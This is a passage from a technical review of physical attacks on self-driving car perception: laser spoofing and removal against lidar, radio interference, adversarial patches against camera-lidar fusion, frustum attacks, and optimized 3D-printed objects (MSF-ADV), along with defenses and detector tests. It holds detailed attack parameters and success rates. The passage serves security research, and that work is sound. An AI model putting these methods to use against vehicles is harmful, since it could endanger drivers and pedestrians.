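Removing an object takes less precision. In what Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues call high-frequency removal, the attacker fires pulses at the receiver at a higher rate than the lidar's own. At an attack frequency f, a false pulse can arrive at any time within an interval of 1/f, so each real point moves to a random distance between zero and c/2f, scattering the points that made up the object's surface. Randomized timing can't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on predicting the next pulse. Outdoors, the attack made five real vehicles disappear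 from the output of Baidu Apollo's lidar network for more than 10 seconds.

The 2025 road tests give the best evidence of how far the attack reaches. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed their laser beside a straight, flat road and began aiming at an approaching car from 110 meters away. They measured how often the car's lidar network missed a pedestrian near the laser, starting when the car was 70 meters from the pedestrian. The table compares the Livox Horizon, which has randomized timing, with the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. Against the AT128, they used an adaptive attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the target. The percentages for no attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

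| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack at 60 km/h | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
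| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong because the network found the pedestrian reliably at 20 to 40 meters without the attack and almost never with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 meters to brake, not counting reaction time, so the pedestrian stayed hidden until it was nearly too late to stop. The AT128 result is convincing only at longer distances. Below 30 meters, the network often missed the pedestrian even without the attack, and the figures show no consistent effect of the laser.

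In the 2023 simulations, fingerprinting cut the success rate of the original removal attack by 63% on average, compared with 35% for randomized timing. In stationary tests, however, the adaptive attack removed 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. When the researchers widened the window to 60 degrees, it removed 90% of the AT128's points and 38% of the XT32's. An attacker can therefore hide a pedestrian or a car from such a lidar more easily than a whole street.

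In the closed-loop test, the car running Autoware stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock car without the attack and hit it at 5 km/h with the attack. Autoware found obstacles by grouping lidar points, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a car that checks its lidar against a camera.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false lidar points to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. According to the paper, earlier work could replace nearly all the points across 80 degrees. The new attack succeeded in urban and indoor settings whose many walls and corners had previously protected the software. Because it disrupts the position estimate rather than adding or removing an object, an output-level check might have no boxes to compare. A signal-level check could still detect a false wall in front of a street that the camera shows as open.

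*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes removal attacks as turning the point cloud into near-random noise, and notes that an individual false point looks no different from a real one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect the overall scatter pattern to be easy to detect. Both can be right, because a detector may detect that something is wrong with part of the point cloud without being able to recover the object that was there.

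A stronger fingerprint may restore some protection. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a lidar chip that varies both the interval Δt between two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if

|Δt_measured − Δt_sent| ≤ τ and |r_measured − r_sent| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same fraction of their light, so the ratio survives the trip. Attack pulses that happen to match the interval usually have the wrong ratio. With a pedestrian 40 meters away, this check preserved 73% of the points under attack, compared with none without it. Nonaka and colleagues ran the experiment indoors and applied the check to recorded data afterwards. They haven't yet shown the chip doing it in real time, and an attacker who relays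 the lidar's own pulses would need a different defense.

### Radio interference and shaped objects

Electromagnetic interference bypasses the lidar's optics. Radio waves induce currents in the sensor's circuits, which can change the measured arrival times or trigger its fault protection. *PhantomLiDAR* tested five commercial lidars and found that interference could remove points on all five, though only some of the points on three. On the VLP-16, it also injected more than 16,000 false points, well above the record for laser attacks on that model.

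The interference works only at short range. It hid a car from a stationary lidar at up to 5.5 meters. With the lidar on a vehicle moving at under 10 km/h, it hid the attacker's own car in 87% of frames when following and, within 4 meters, in 84% when parked at the roadside. It also switched off two lidar models completely, from 30 and 50 centimeters. An attacker could get that close to a car waiting at a traffic light, and the lidar would stay off until someone restarted it. The attack needs less precise aim than a laser, since the antenna could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide the target.

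A shaped object needs no signal or timing. Its surfaces reflect the laser pulses from unusual positions, and the detection network misreads the resulting cluster. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object on a car's roof that hid the whole car from lidar perception with an 80% success rate. The object also appears in camera images, so shape is the clearest exception to the rule of one channel per sensor.

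### The channels compared

| Channel | Effect on the camera | Effect on the lidar | Best demonstrated reach | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and printed patches | Changes color and texture, which can cause missed objects and wrong labels | Leaves the shape intact; can weaken the echo | 25 m (Chen and colleagues) | Moving vehicle |
| Visible projected or flickering light | Adds shapes or stripes, mostly in weak ambient light | None shown | Equivalent of about 20 m | Laboratory bench |
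| Infrared light aimed at signs | Adds a pattern that people can't see, if the camera has no infrared filter | None shown | 20 m (Kühr and colleagues) | Physical tests; moving vehicle at up to 30 km/h in Zimmer and colleagues' work |
| Laser injection | None shown; an unfiltered camera might record a bright spot | Adds false points along the lidar's beams | False wall in front of a car at 60 km/h (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) | Moving vehicle |
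| Laser removal | As for injection | Scatters or deletes real points | Pedestrian hidden from 70 m down to 20 m, at 60 km/h (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) | Moving vehicle |
| Electromagnetic interference | Shown in separate experiments | Shifts, removes or adds points; can switch the sensor off | 5.5 m stationary, 4 m moving (*PhantomLiDAR*) | Outdoors and moving vehicle |
| Shaped object | Changes outline and shading | Changes the positions of points | No comparable distance | Varies |

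The reach figures measure different things. For paint and light on a sign, the figure is the distance from the car to the sign, and the attacker may have left long ago. For a laser or an antenna, the attacker's equipment has to be near the car and working as the car passes. The success criteria also differ, so readers can use the table to see that a channel has worked at a given distance, but not to rank the channels by danger.

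### When one channel reaches both sensors

Paint can affect a lidar's data by changing how much laser light comes back. For a surface that fills the beam, the returning power is proportional to ρ/R², where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects and R is its distance. The maximum range is therefore proportional to √ρ, so a surface that reflects 10% should disappear at a third of the distance of one that reflects 90%. Nonaka and colleagues measured something close to this. Their prototype detected a 90% target at up to 120 meters and a 10% target at up to 50 meters.

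The dark target still appeared in the right place because the echo's arrival time didn't change. An ordinary coating can delete points but can't move them or create new ones. It also stops working as the car approaches. Extrapolating the same rule suggests that this prototype could detect a surface that reflects 1% of the light from up to about 16 meters away, which would be shorter than the braking distance at 60 km/h. A more powerful lidar would detect the surface from farther away.

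Researchers have also built removal attacks from special materials. *MOBA* (2025) refers to objects whose shape and material absorb lidar beams and leave blind spots, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which itself studies mirrors, mentions reflective materials that leave gaps in the data. One coating could perhaps hide an object from the lidar while its printed pattern hid it from the camera, but this remains a conjecture. Such a coating would be a serious problem for a cross-sensor detector, which would find neither a box nor a cluster of points. The detector would have to treat missing echoes as suspicious, although dark cars and wet roads produce them too.

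A laser aimed at a lidar might also disturb a camera, because many lidars work at 905 nanometers, a wavelength that camera chips can record. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues removed the infrared-blocking filter from an ordinary camera and used it to track the target lidar, whose light appeared as a bright spot from more than 100 meters away. At close range, the light also caused false reflections inside the lens. A car's camera could record an attack laser too if it lacked this filter, especially if it sat next to the lidar on the roof.

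That shows only that the camera can register the light. To fool a detector, the laser would also have to make the camera image agree with the altered point cloud. A bright spot doesn't look like the car or wall that the false points represent, so it would more likely add a second sign of an attack. The glare could help an attacker if it happened to cover the pedestrian whose points the laser was removing, but that too is a conjecture.

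Infrared attacks on cameras are unlikely to also affect the lidar. Kühr and colleagues built a display that emits light at 860 nanometers, close to the wavelength of some lidars. But light from low-power lamps could create a lidar point only if it resembled a lidar pulse, which at its peak is far stronger than sunlight.

Electromagnetic interference is a more plausible way to reach both sensors. *PhantomLiDAR* cites separate work in which interference altered a camera's output. Interference can therefore affect each sensor, but it is again conjecture that one transmitter could produce matching effects in both at once. The five lidars responded to different frequencies, which suggests that a signal that works on the lidar won't generally work on the camera too.

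Unlike the other channels, shape has already been shown to have this effect with physical objects. A dent or bulge changes both the shading in an image and the positions of the lidar points. These changes are consistent because both sensors record the same real surface, so the attacker has nothing to synchronize. The effect may also extend to radar, since Khan and colleagues describe work in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

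## Testing against attackers who reach only one sensor

An attacker who can change only the lidar data can still evade the detector if the false data is consistent with the true camera image. If the detector checks only that each lidar object lines up with a camera object, false points at any distance inside a real car's frustum will pass.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested fusion networks against lidar spoofing with and without this trick, and the results were very different.

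### False points with nothing to match in the image

The first tests used naive spoofing, which ignores the camera's view. Each cluster of 10 to 200 false points imitated the pattern of a partly hidden car and appeared 5 to 8 meters in front of the victim vehicle. The attack worked consistently against lidar-only networks when it used at least 60 points.

Naive spoofing did much worse against fusion. Two of the four fusion networks, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, find objects in the image and then search for lidar points in the frustum behind each one. The other two, AVOD and EPNet, combine features from both sensors. The attack's success rate was mostly below 5% against Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD. EPNet was more vulnerable, but it was also unreliable without an attack, since nearly 40% of its detections on clean data were false.

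None of these networks had a separate mismatch detector. Ordinary fusion already filters out most phantoms that have no counterpart in the image, so a detector that catches naive spoofing may add little to a car with such a network.

### False points in line with a real car

In Hallyburton and colleagues' *frustum attack*, the attacker places false points in front of or behind a real car, inside its frustum. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the car is.

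In one example, a car 25 meters ahead produced 238 lidar points, and the researchers added 20 false points around a position 7 meters behind it. Because Frustum PointNet expects one object per frustum, it reported a car at the false position and missed the real one. An output-level check that compares boxes in the image would still find one camera box and one matching lidar box.

It isn't clear why 20 points could outweigh 238. A real car blocks the laser beams, so the space behind it normally contains no lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest that the networks may have overfitted to this empty region or be inherently vulnerable there, but they leave the explanation to future work. The exact pattern of points seems to matter little, because randomly scattered points worked almost as well as points arranged in the outline of a car.

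Defenses that use only lidar data didn't help much. CARLO rejects a detected object if many lidar points seem to have passed through it, but few do when the false car is behind a real one, because the real car blocks the beams. More than 99% of the sampled frustum attacks on the four fusion networks still succeeded with CARLO running. Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind each object, missed 57.8% to 90.5% of the attacks. It also rejected 64.4% to 96.9% of the real objects, which makes it unusable in a car in that form.

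The researchers reached their verdict on LIFE, Liu and Park's detector, by argument rather than testing. But Liu and Park themselves list false points behind or very near real objects as a common cause of its failures.

LIFE has this weakness even though its stereo cameras can measure distance, partly because its corresponding-point method starts from the images. The frustum attack leaves the real car's 238 lidar points in place, so image points on the car still have a match. The opposite comparison would start from each lidar point and check whether the cameras detect a surface at that distance. A lidar point 32 meters away would fail this check if the cameras showed a solid car at 25 meters in the same direction.

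### Attackable cars and successful attacks

To measure how widespread the weakness is, Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on cars from the KITTI recordings. They tested the four fusion networks and three lidar-only networks. For each car that a network could detect without an attack, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 meters in front of the car to 30 meters behind it.

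A car counts as *attackable* if at least one of these settings works. When success meant that the network reported a false car near the added points, nearly 100% of cars 15 to 60 meters away were attackable for every network except Frustum ConvNet, whose figure dipped between 40 and 60 meters. Making the real car disappear was harder. At 35 meters, some setting did this for about half of the cars, for every network except EPNet.

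Attackability is not a success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 500 settings on every car, and each setting works 1% of the time, independently of the others. The share of attackable cars is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

even though any single attempt would fail 99 times in 100. An attacker on the road can't run the victim's network hundreds of times on the current scene and pick the best setting. The near-100% figure therefore shows that almost every car has a weak spot, without showing how often an attacker would hit it.

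Other results suggest that the attack is not very hard to carry out. For nearly all the networks, the smallest cluster of false points that worked averaged fewer than 20 points, and adding points beyond about 60 helped little. Success rates also rose with the distance between the false points and the real car. They were low when the two were very close, because the network then merged both clusters into one detection. A defender can therefore expect that an attacker will usually need to place the false points some distance from the car.

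### From single frames to a moving car

A false detection in one frame may not affect driving, because tracking software combines detections over time and discards those that don't fit an object's expected motion. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore added a tracker that rejected detections too far from their predicted position.

In a scene with a car 35 meters away, ten clusters of 65 points were inserted over two seconds, arranged to make the car seem to accelerate toward the victim. The network detected eight of the ten clusters. The tracker accepted all eight and then predicted a collision in just over a second. In a highway scene, five clusters over one second made the car in front seem to pull away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the gap even though it had not grown.

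They also attacked Baidu Apollo in a simulator. They could not alter the simulated sensor data live, so they recorded a drive, added the false points afterwards, ran Apollo on the result, and replayed its commands. Apollo detected an object between its car and the car ahead, and braked hard.

The physical demonstration was more limited. The researchers placed stable false points at chosen distances in line with a target car, first with the car stationary and then with it moving. The victim and the spoofer stayed still in both cases, so the demonstration didn't test an attacker who has to keep points in line with one moving car while aiming at the lidar of another. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have since aimed a laser at a car driving at 60 km/h, but their false wall didn't have to stay in line with a second vehicle. The frustum attack also requires control over the distance of the false points,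 and randomized pulse timing in the lidar makes that much harder.

### How far a true image pins down distance

A detector could expose the frustum attack by checking distance as well as direction. An object of width W at distance R spans an angle of

θ = 2 · arctan(W / 2R).

A car 1.8 meters wide spans 4.1 degrees at 25 meters and 3.2 degrees at 32 meters. If false lidar points move the car's reported position from 25 to 32 meters, the car still spans 4.1 degrees in the unaltered camera image. To span that angle at 32 meters, an object would have to be 2.3 meters wide, which is plausible for a truck but not for an ordinary car.

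If the attacker moves the reported position of a car at distance R back by Δ, the car's implied width grows by a factor of 1 + Δ/R. The size check works only when that factor exceeds the normal variation between cars. If cars range from 1.6 to 2.0 meters wide, a car whose image spans 4.1 degrees could be anywhere from about 22 to 28 meters away. A 7-meter shift is obvious at 25 meters because it raises the implied width by 28%. At 60 meters, the same shift raises it by only 12%, from 1.8 to 2.0 meters, so the check misses it because the width is still within the normal range.

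The point where the tires meet the road gives a second distance estimate that doesn't depend on the car's width. On a flat road, with a camera 1.5 meters above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the bottom of the car appears 60 pixels below the horizon at 25 meters and 47 pixels below it at 32 meters. But if the front of the victim's car tilts by half a degree, the image shifts by about 9 pixels, and the estimate can change from 25 to 29 meters. Braking and hills would cause some mismatch even without an attack.

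A depth network can combine many such cues. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2021 framework detects optical attacks on cameras and lidars, put the error at around 9% for one of the best single-camera networks of the time and less than 2% for a leading stereo network. A 9% error is 2.3 meters at a distance of 25 meters, about a third of the 7-meter shift. At 60 meters it is 5.4 meters, so a 7-meter shift would look much like ordinary noise. Single-camera networks have improved since then, and *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) says recent ones perform nearly as well as stereo methods.

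Stereo has its own limit at long range. It relies on disparity, the number of pixels by which an object's position differs between the two images. With focal length f in pixels and a distance b between the cameras, an object with disparity d is at distance

z = f · b / d.

Zhang and colleagues convert the lidar distances into disparities and compare them with the stereo result. They count a pixel as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. For a pair of cameras with f = 1,000 and b = 0.5 meters, the 3-pixel condition is stricter beyond about 8 meters. The table applies the rule to such a pair, assuming a perfect stereo estimate.

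| Distance to the real car | Disparity | Smallest shift toward the victim that breaks the rule | Smallest shift away from the victim that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 33.3 pixels | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| 25 m | 20.0 pixels | 3.3 m | 4.4 m |
| 35 m | 14.3 pixels | 6.1 m | 9.3 m |
| 50 m | 10.0 pixels | 11.5 m | 21.4 m |
| 60 m | 8.3 pixels | 15.9 m | 33.8 m |

The 7-meter example at 25 meters easily breaks the rule. At 60 meters, none of the positions that Hallyburton and colleagues tried would break it, because those positions extended only 10 meters in front of the car and 30 meters behind it. A tighter rule, cameras mounted farther apart or sharper images would extend the check's useful range. A car counts as attackable if any displacement works, so the attackability figures don't show how many cars would remain attackable if the attacker had to stay within these limits. An evaluator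 could find out by counting only the settings that pass the depth check.

At 25 meters, an attacker who knows the rule could still try to move the car back by 4 meters. This is the case to test, although the attack may fail because it did so badly at small displacements.

### Tests of depth checks

Zhang and colleagues tested their check on 1,000 sets of KITTI recordings. Across the whole view, the check computes the share of pixels with a lidar point that are inconsistent, and it raises an alarm when that share exceeds a threshold. The share was below 20% in most clean scenes and above 25% in most attacked scenes. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the check caught 99.89% of attacks, averaged over every combination of attacked sensors. A check that matched detected objects caught at most 65.3%. The simulated attacks often covered no object or only part of one, so the object-matching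 check had little to compare.

The attacks in this test were large and crude. The false lidar object was 2.5 meters wide and only 6 to 10 meters away, and the camera attack was a round patch of glare. In a separate test, the detection rate approached 100% once the false object was 1.5 meters wide and was lower for narrower objects. Glare that covered 5% to 15% of the image mostly escaped detection, but it also did little harm to a standard object detector.

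The test did not include the frustum attack, and a score over the whole view is poorly suited to detecting it. If 20,000 lidar points fall within the image, 200 false ones can raise the share of inconsistent pixels by at most one percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between clean scenes. Scoring each car separately is better but still not enough if the score counts points, because in the earlier example only 20 of the 258 points in the car's frustum were false. The detector should instead compare the distance the perception software reports for the car with the distance the camera implies, because the 20 false points had their effect by changing the reported distance.

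Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, ran a similar test, comparing an ordinary fusion design with two defended ones. The first defended design had a monitor that measures how well the sensors' data agree. The second estimated 3D positions from single camera images, tracked the camera and lidar objects separately, and then combined the tracks. In that design, a false car at 32 meters in the lidar track would conflict with a camera track that puts the car near 25 meters.

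A version of the frustum attack caused safety-critical incidents in about 60% of cases against the ordinary fusion design. The monitor cut the success rate of simple phantom attacks to below 30%, but only the design with separate tracks prevented safety-critical outcomes for every attack tested. In a revised version of the study, *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), the monitor cut the success rate of phantom attacks to below 20%, and the design with separate tracks cut the rate of safety-critical incidents to below 5% for all attacks.

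These results are the most direct evidence that distance estimates from a camera can counter the frustum attack. The attack came from malicious software inside the lidar, and such software can edit distances more precisely than a laser can. But the software had access only to the lidar data and had no information about the defense, so it couldn't keep the displacement within the camera's margin of error. The tests therefore don't show how the defense would perform against an adaptive attack.

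A detector can instead compare each lidar frame with earlier ones. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the points that make up an object move coherently from frame to frame. On nuScenes recordings, it detected more than 85% of spoofed objects with a false positive rate below 10%. This check doesn't depend on the camera's depth estimate, so a car could run it alongside a camera–lidar mismatch detector.

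An attacker who reaches only the camera can still falsify the depth estimate. *DoubleStar* (2021) used projected light to create false depth in stereo cameras, with only coarse control over the false distance. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* used a small lens in front of the camera to change an object's apparent size and therefore its estimated depth. If the lidar data are accurate, either attack creates the kind of mismatch a depth check is meant to detect. Either could help a lidar spoofer only if the false depth matched the false lidar points, which would require a second device.

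### Deceiving fusion through the camera

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used adversarial patches to attack fusion networks through the camera alone. They asked whether true lidar data would protect a network from a corrupted image.

A simplified fusion network shows why it might not. Let a_j be the features from the image and b_j the features from the lidar data. The network combines them into fused features

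c_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j + Σ_j v_ij · b_j,

where w and v are learned weights. If a patch changes the first image feature by Δ, every fused feature c_i changes by w_i1 · Δ. The lidar terms stay correct, but nothing in the sum requires them to be consistent with the image terms.

In a white-box attack, Cheng and colleagues first found the parts of the image where changes did the most harm, then optimized a patch to lower the confidence scores of detected objects. Four of the six fusion networks were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves. The other two, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams, were sensitive to changes across the whole scene, so a patch on the road could hide objects near it. The table gives the main results, with average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection counted as valid if its confidence score was at least 0.3.

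| Test | Measure | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch, BEVFusion-PKU | Mean average precision | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| Road patch, BEVFusion-MIT | Mean average precision | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| Road patch, the four other fusion networks | Mean average precision | 0.724–0.850 | 0.716–0.862 |
| Patch on a car, average of six fusion networks | Score of that car | 0.728 | 0.156 |
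| Patch on a car, camera-only network | Score of that car | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| Printed road patch, BEVFusion-PKU | Average score of three pedestrians | 0.672 | 0.217 |

The patch on a car worked against all six fusion networks, so true lidar data did not protect any of them. Their scores for the car fell by an average of 79%, only slightly less than the camera-only network's 90%. Other objects in the scene were almost unaffected.

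The researchers tailored these patches to particular scenes. They optimized the road patch on the first half of one recording of a car waiting at a traffic light and tested it on the second half. They did the same with a recording of a car following another. An attacker would need full access to the network, as well as recordings of the target place or vehicle.

The road patch worked only at close range. In a test with a larger version, it cut BEVFusion-PKU's mean average precision by 59% from 9 meters away, by 9% from 9.5 meters, and hardly at all from 10 meters. That range suits an attack on a car stopped at a junction better than on one approaching at speed. The patch on a car worked from farther away. In a simulator, a patch one meter square lowered the car's score from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 meters, while one half a meter square had little effect at that distance.

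For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch and asked three people to stand in the positions of pedestrians from a nuScenes recording. They photographed the scene with a phone on a tripod, then substituted the photographs for the front camera images in 30 frames and kept the original lidar data. This is reasonable evidence that the patch survives printing and photography, but it can't show how a cross-sensor detector would respond, because the photographs and lidar data come from different streets. Any small mismatch could come from the substitution, and the old lidar data can't contain any trace of the patch.

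Cheng and colleagues did not run a mismatch check in any of their experiments. They only mention that an anomaly detector might raise an alarm if the sensors' data are inconsistent.

A check could probably have caught these attacks. The lidar data were accurate, and several of these networks perform nearly as well with lidar alone. On the full nuScenes benchmark, DeepInteraction, one of the six, has a mean average precision of 0.692 with lidar alone and 0.699 with both sensors. A lidar-only network running alongside the fusion network would probably have kept detecting the car with the patch. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues found that camera-only attacks had little effect on safety in their fusion designs, which rely heavily on lidar for 3D positions. Their attacker also had no access to the perception model, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

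However, the detector's success would depend heavily on what it compares. The patch is designed to corrupt the fused result, and a separate camera network might still recognize the patched car. The camera and lidar networks would then agree, while the fusion network used for driving missed the car. A depth check could also miss the attack, because a flat patch on a car's rear doesn't have to change the estimated distance. To catch this attack reliably, the detector would have to compare the fused list of objects with the objects detected from each sensor alone. Testing that would require camera and lidar data recorded together, with the printed patch in the scene.

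## The 3D-printed object that camera and lidar both miss

Changing an object's shape changes the data from both camera and lidar at once, so the attacker has nothing to synchronize. Cao and colleagues use this in MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion), a hiding attack intended to make a car drive into a solid object in its lane. The method could also alter color, but they changed only the shape. The project's website explains that color changes would make the object more conspicuous and harder to print, and that shape alone already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

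### How the method chooses a shape

The method starts with a digital mesh of an ordinary object, a set of points (vertices) joined into small flat faces, and moves the vertices. If S is the original mesh and S′ the altered one, MSF-ADV looks for the S′ that minimizes

mean over t of [c_cam(t(S′)) + c_lidar(t(S′))] + λ · r(S′, S),

where no vertex may move farther than ε along any axis.

Here c_cam and c_lidar are the camera and lidar networks' confidence scores for the object. Each t shifts and turns the object slightly, and averaging over many of them favors a shape that keeps evading detection as the car approaches. The term r, weighted by λ, is large when neighboring vertices move by different amounts, so penalizing it keeps the surface smooth enough to print.

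Cao and colleagues add the camera and lidar networks' confidence scores because they attacked Baidu Apollo and Autoware, whose rule-based fusion cannot recover an object that both networks miss.

The formula resembles the one for a joint digital attack, but it has no disagreement score, and λ controls only smoothness. MSF-ADV is therefore an adaptive attack against fusion, but not against a mismatch detector.

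The camera and lidar views of the object match because both come from one mesh. For each candidate shape, the program traces the lidar's beams to the mesh, uses the calibration matrix to convert the mesh to the camera's coordinates, and draws it into the image. If the optimizer raises a bump by a centimeter, the lidar points and the shading change together. The optimizer can't put the object at 10 meters in the image and 12 meters in the point cloud. Printing the object preserves this match because both sensors then record the same physical surface.

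The attack is white-box and requires camera and lidar recordings of the target road. The lidar network sorts points into grid cells before processing them, which makes the attack hard to optimize. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing and gives no indication of which direction would help. Cao and colleagues replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation during optimization.

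A genetic algorithm, which searches by trial and error without that approximation, succeeded in only 9% of scenes after trying 2,000 shapes in each, while the full method succeeded in every scene after 1,000. An attacker without access to the networks could reuse a shape designed for other networks. That worked about 75% of the time on average across four pairs of networks, but some pairs had a network in common, which makes transfer easier.

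### Results in recorded scenes

In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues inserted digital objects into 100 KITTI scenes in which the networks always detected the unaltered object. They tested four pairs of networks, each combining one of two Apollo lidar networks with either Apollo's camera network or YOLO v3, the camera network in Autoware. They placed the object 7 meters ahead, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h), and counted a success only if both networks in the pair missed the altered version.

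The attack succeeded with every altered traffic cone and bench. With a toy car large enough for a child to sit in, it succeeded 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Cao and colleagues point out that the networks' training data contained many cars, which may have made the toy car harder to hide.

In these tests ε was 2 centimeters, so a vertex could move at most 2√3 ≈ 3.5 centimeters. The cone's vertices moved 3.3 centimeters on average, close to that maximum. For the cone and the newest Apollo networks, the success rate fell to 93% when ε was 1 centimeter and 76% when it was half a centimeter. Random deformation that moved the vertices by a similar average distance succeeded in only 8% of scenes. The exact pattern matters far more than the amount of damage, so an ordinary battered cone is unlikely to have the same effect.

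Cao and colleagues optimized the shapes separately for each scene, so these rates apply to an attacker who has prepared for a particular stretch of road. In another test, they moved the cone to random positions 5 to 35 meters ahead. The average success rate was about 96% for shapes optimized over many positions and 80% for shapes optimized without averaging over positions. The cone always stayed within 10 centimeters of the lane's center line, so the test provides little evidence of how it would look from a neighboring lane.

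In an online survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the unaltered one. The low figure for the unaltered cone may reflect imperfect rendering.

Cao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to two weaknesses of neural networks, which are sensitive to small changes in their input and have trouble detecting small objects. Because of the second weakness, the results may not apply to an object as large as a parked truck. The largest object tested was 1.6 meters along its longest side, and the researchers avoided full-size cars because they are hard to print.

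### Printed objects and simulated driving

The other tests involved printed objects or a driving simulator. The table compares them with the tests in recorded scenes.

| Test | Sensors | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects inserted into 100 KITTI scenes | Camera and lidar, with a digital object | Detected in every scene | Missed by both networks in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size 75 cm cube on a road | Lidar only | 84 detections in 99 frames | 1 detection in 108 frames |
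| Cone in a 1:6.67 scale model | Real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both networks at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator | Simulated camera and lidar | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

For the full-size test, Cao and colleagues drove a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar around a printed cube that looked like a rock. They compared it with an ordinary box of the same size. The attack targeted an older Apollo lidar network, version 2.5. The difference in detection was very large, but successive frames from one drive show nearly the same view and aren't independent trials.

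The researchers lost access to the car before they could run full-size tests with a camera. But according to the project's website, which lists a camera network for this test, both sensors missed the cube in every frame. The paper reports only lidar results, including one frame in which the lidar network detected the cube. Since the website gives no camera counts, the full-size result should be treated as evidence about lidar alone. Cao, Wang and colleagues' *Demo*, a short summary from 2022, presents the same cube without new measurements.

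The scale model is the only physical test of both sensors. The researchers printed a cone about 15 centimeters tall, placed it on a paper road, and recorded it with an iPhone 8 Plus and a Velodyne VLP-16. They then enlarged the point cloud to full scale. When they tested the same cone on the older lidar network, the camera and lidar networks both missed it at 17 of 20 positions, but the unaltered cone was detected at only 16. The camera network was the same in both tests, so only the lidar half of the attack had to transfer.

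The 20 positions were within a 6-centimeter square about 45 centimeters from the sensors, equivalent to 3 to 3.5 meters from the car at full scale. The researchers chose this area because the networks detected the unaltered cone most reliably there, which makes the comparison fair. But this distance is much shorter than the 7-meter braking distance from their digital tests. A car that detected the cone at 15 meters and lost it at 3 would already have had time to stop. The website also has a video in which the camera and lidar move and neither network ever detects the altered cone, but it gives no success rates by distance.

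Scaling also magnifies measurement errors. A range error of 1 centimeter in the laboratory becomes 6.7 centimeters in the enlarged point cloud. If the printed cone kept to the 2-centimeter limit, its surface changes were at most 3 millimeters along each axis, too small for a typical lidar to measure reliably at a single point. The unaltered cone went through the same process and remained detectable, so the altered shape probably mattered. But a full-size cone could still produce quite different lidar data.

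In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road. In every run, it stopped for the ordinary cone and hit the altered one. According to the logs, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame of the approach. The runs repeated one scenario with only small random variations in the simulation. The simulated cone was also a perfect digital copy, without printing errors or dirt.

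### What Cao and colleagues did not test

Cao and colleagues never placed a full-size object in front of a real vehicle that used both sensors, citing cost and safety. They also left network-based fusion to future work. Their method could in principle target such a network by minimizing the confidence of its fused output, but the success rates for rule-based fusion don't show how well the attack would work on a network.

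None of the experiments included a mismatch detector. An output-level check would have had no boxes to compare. How a signal-level check would have responded is unknown, because the lidar still receives echoes from a solid object. Whether two accurate records of that object count as forged agreement is a separate question.

A separate emergency braking system might also have stopped the car. Cao and colleagues reply that such systems are unreliable, citing a 60% failure rate in tests of popular cars. But that figure comes from a news report about pedestrians, so it may not apply to a cone or a rock.

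It is also unclear which commercial vehicles the attack would affect. By May 2021, Cao and colleagues had notified 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles. Of the 19 that replied, most were still investigating whether they were vulnerable. Khan and colleagues, who reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception, still listed limited real-world testing as a gap in 2026.

### Defenses

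Cao and colleagues tried two kinds of defense, both meant to make the networks themselves harder to fool. The first processes the sensor data before the networks receive it. They tested reduced numerical precision, median smoothing, JPEG compression, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Median smoothing worked best, reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect.

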